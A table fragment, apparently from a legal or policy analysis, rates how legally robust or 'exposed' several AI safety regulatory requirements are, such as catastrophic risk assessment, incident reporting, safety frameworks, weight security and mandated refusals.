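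| Assess overall catastrophic risk | Exposed | Strong for loss of control; weaker for weapons | Exposed | Strong for loss of control; less proof for weapons | Exposed, because the state could ask only for results |
| Summarize risks from internal use | Exposed if the developer must rate the risk | Strong | Exposed if the developer must rate the risk | Strong after the 2026 incidents | Fairly strong, because outsiders can't see the model |
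| Report safety incidents | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Write and publish a safety framework | Exposed | Fairly strong, because the developer chooses its safeguards | Exposed where it explains which risks are acceptable | Strong, but little evidence yet that frameworks reduce risk | Exposed, especially on publication |
| Run tests and secure model weights | Strong, because this is probably conduct | Strong | Does not arise | Strong | Strong |
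| Make a model refuse certain questions | Strong, because the developer gives no opinion to the state | Exposed | Does not arise | Strong if tests show expert-level help with weapons | Exposed if refusals cover public information |
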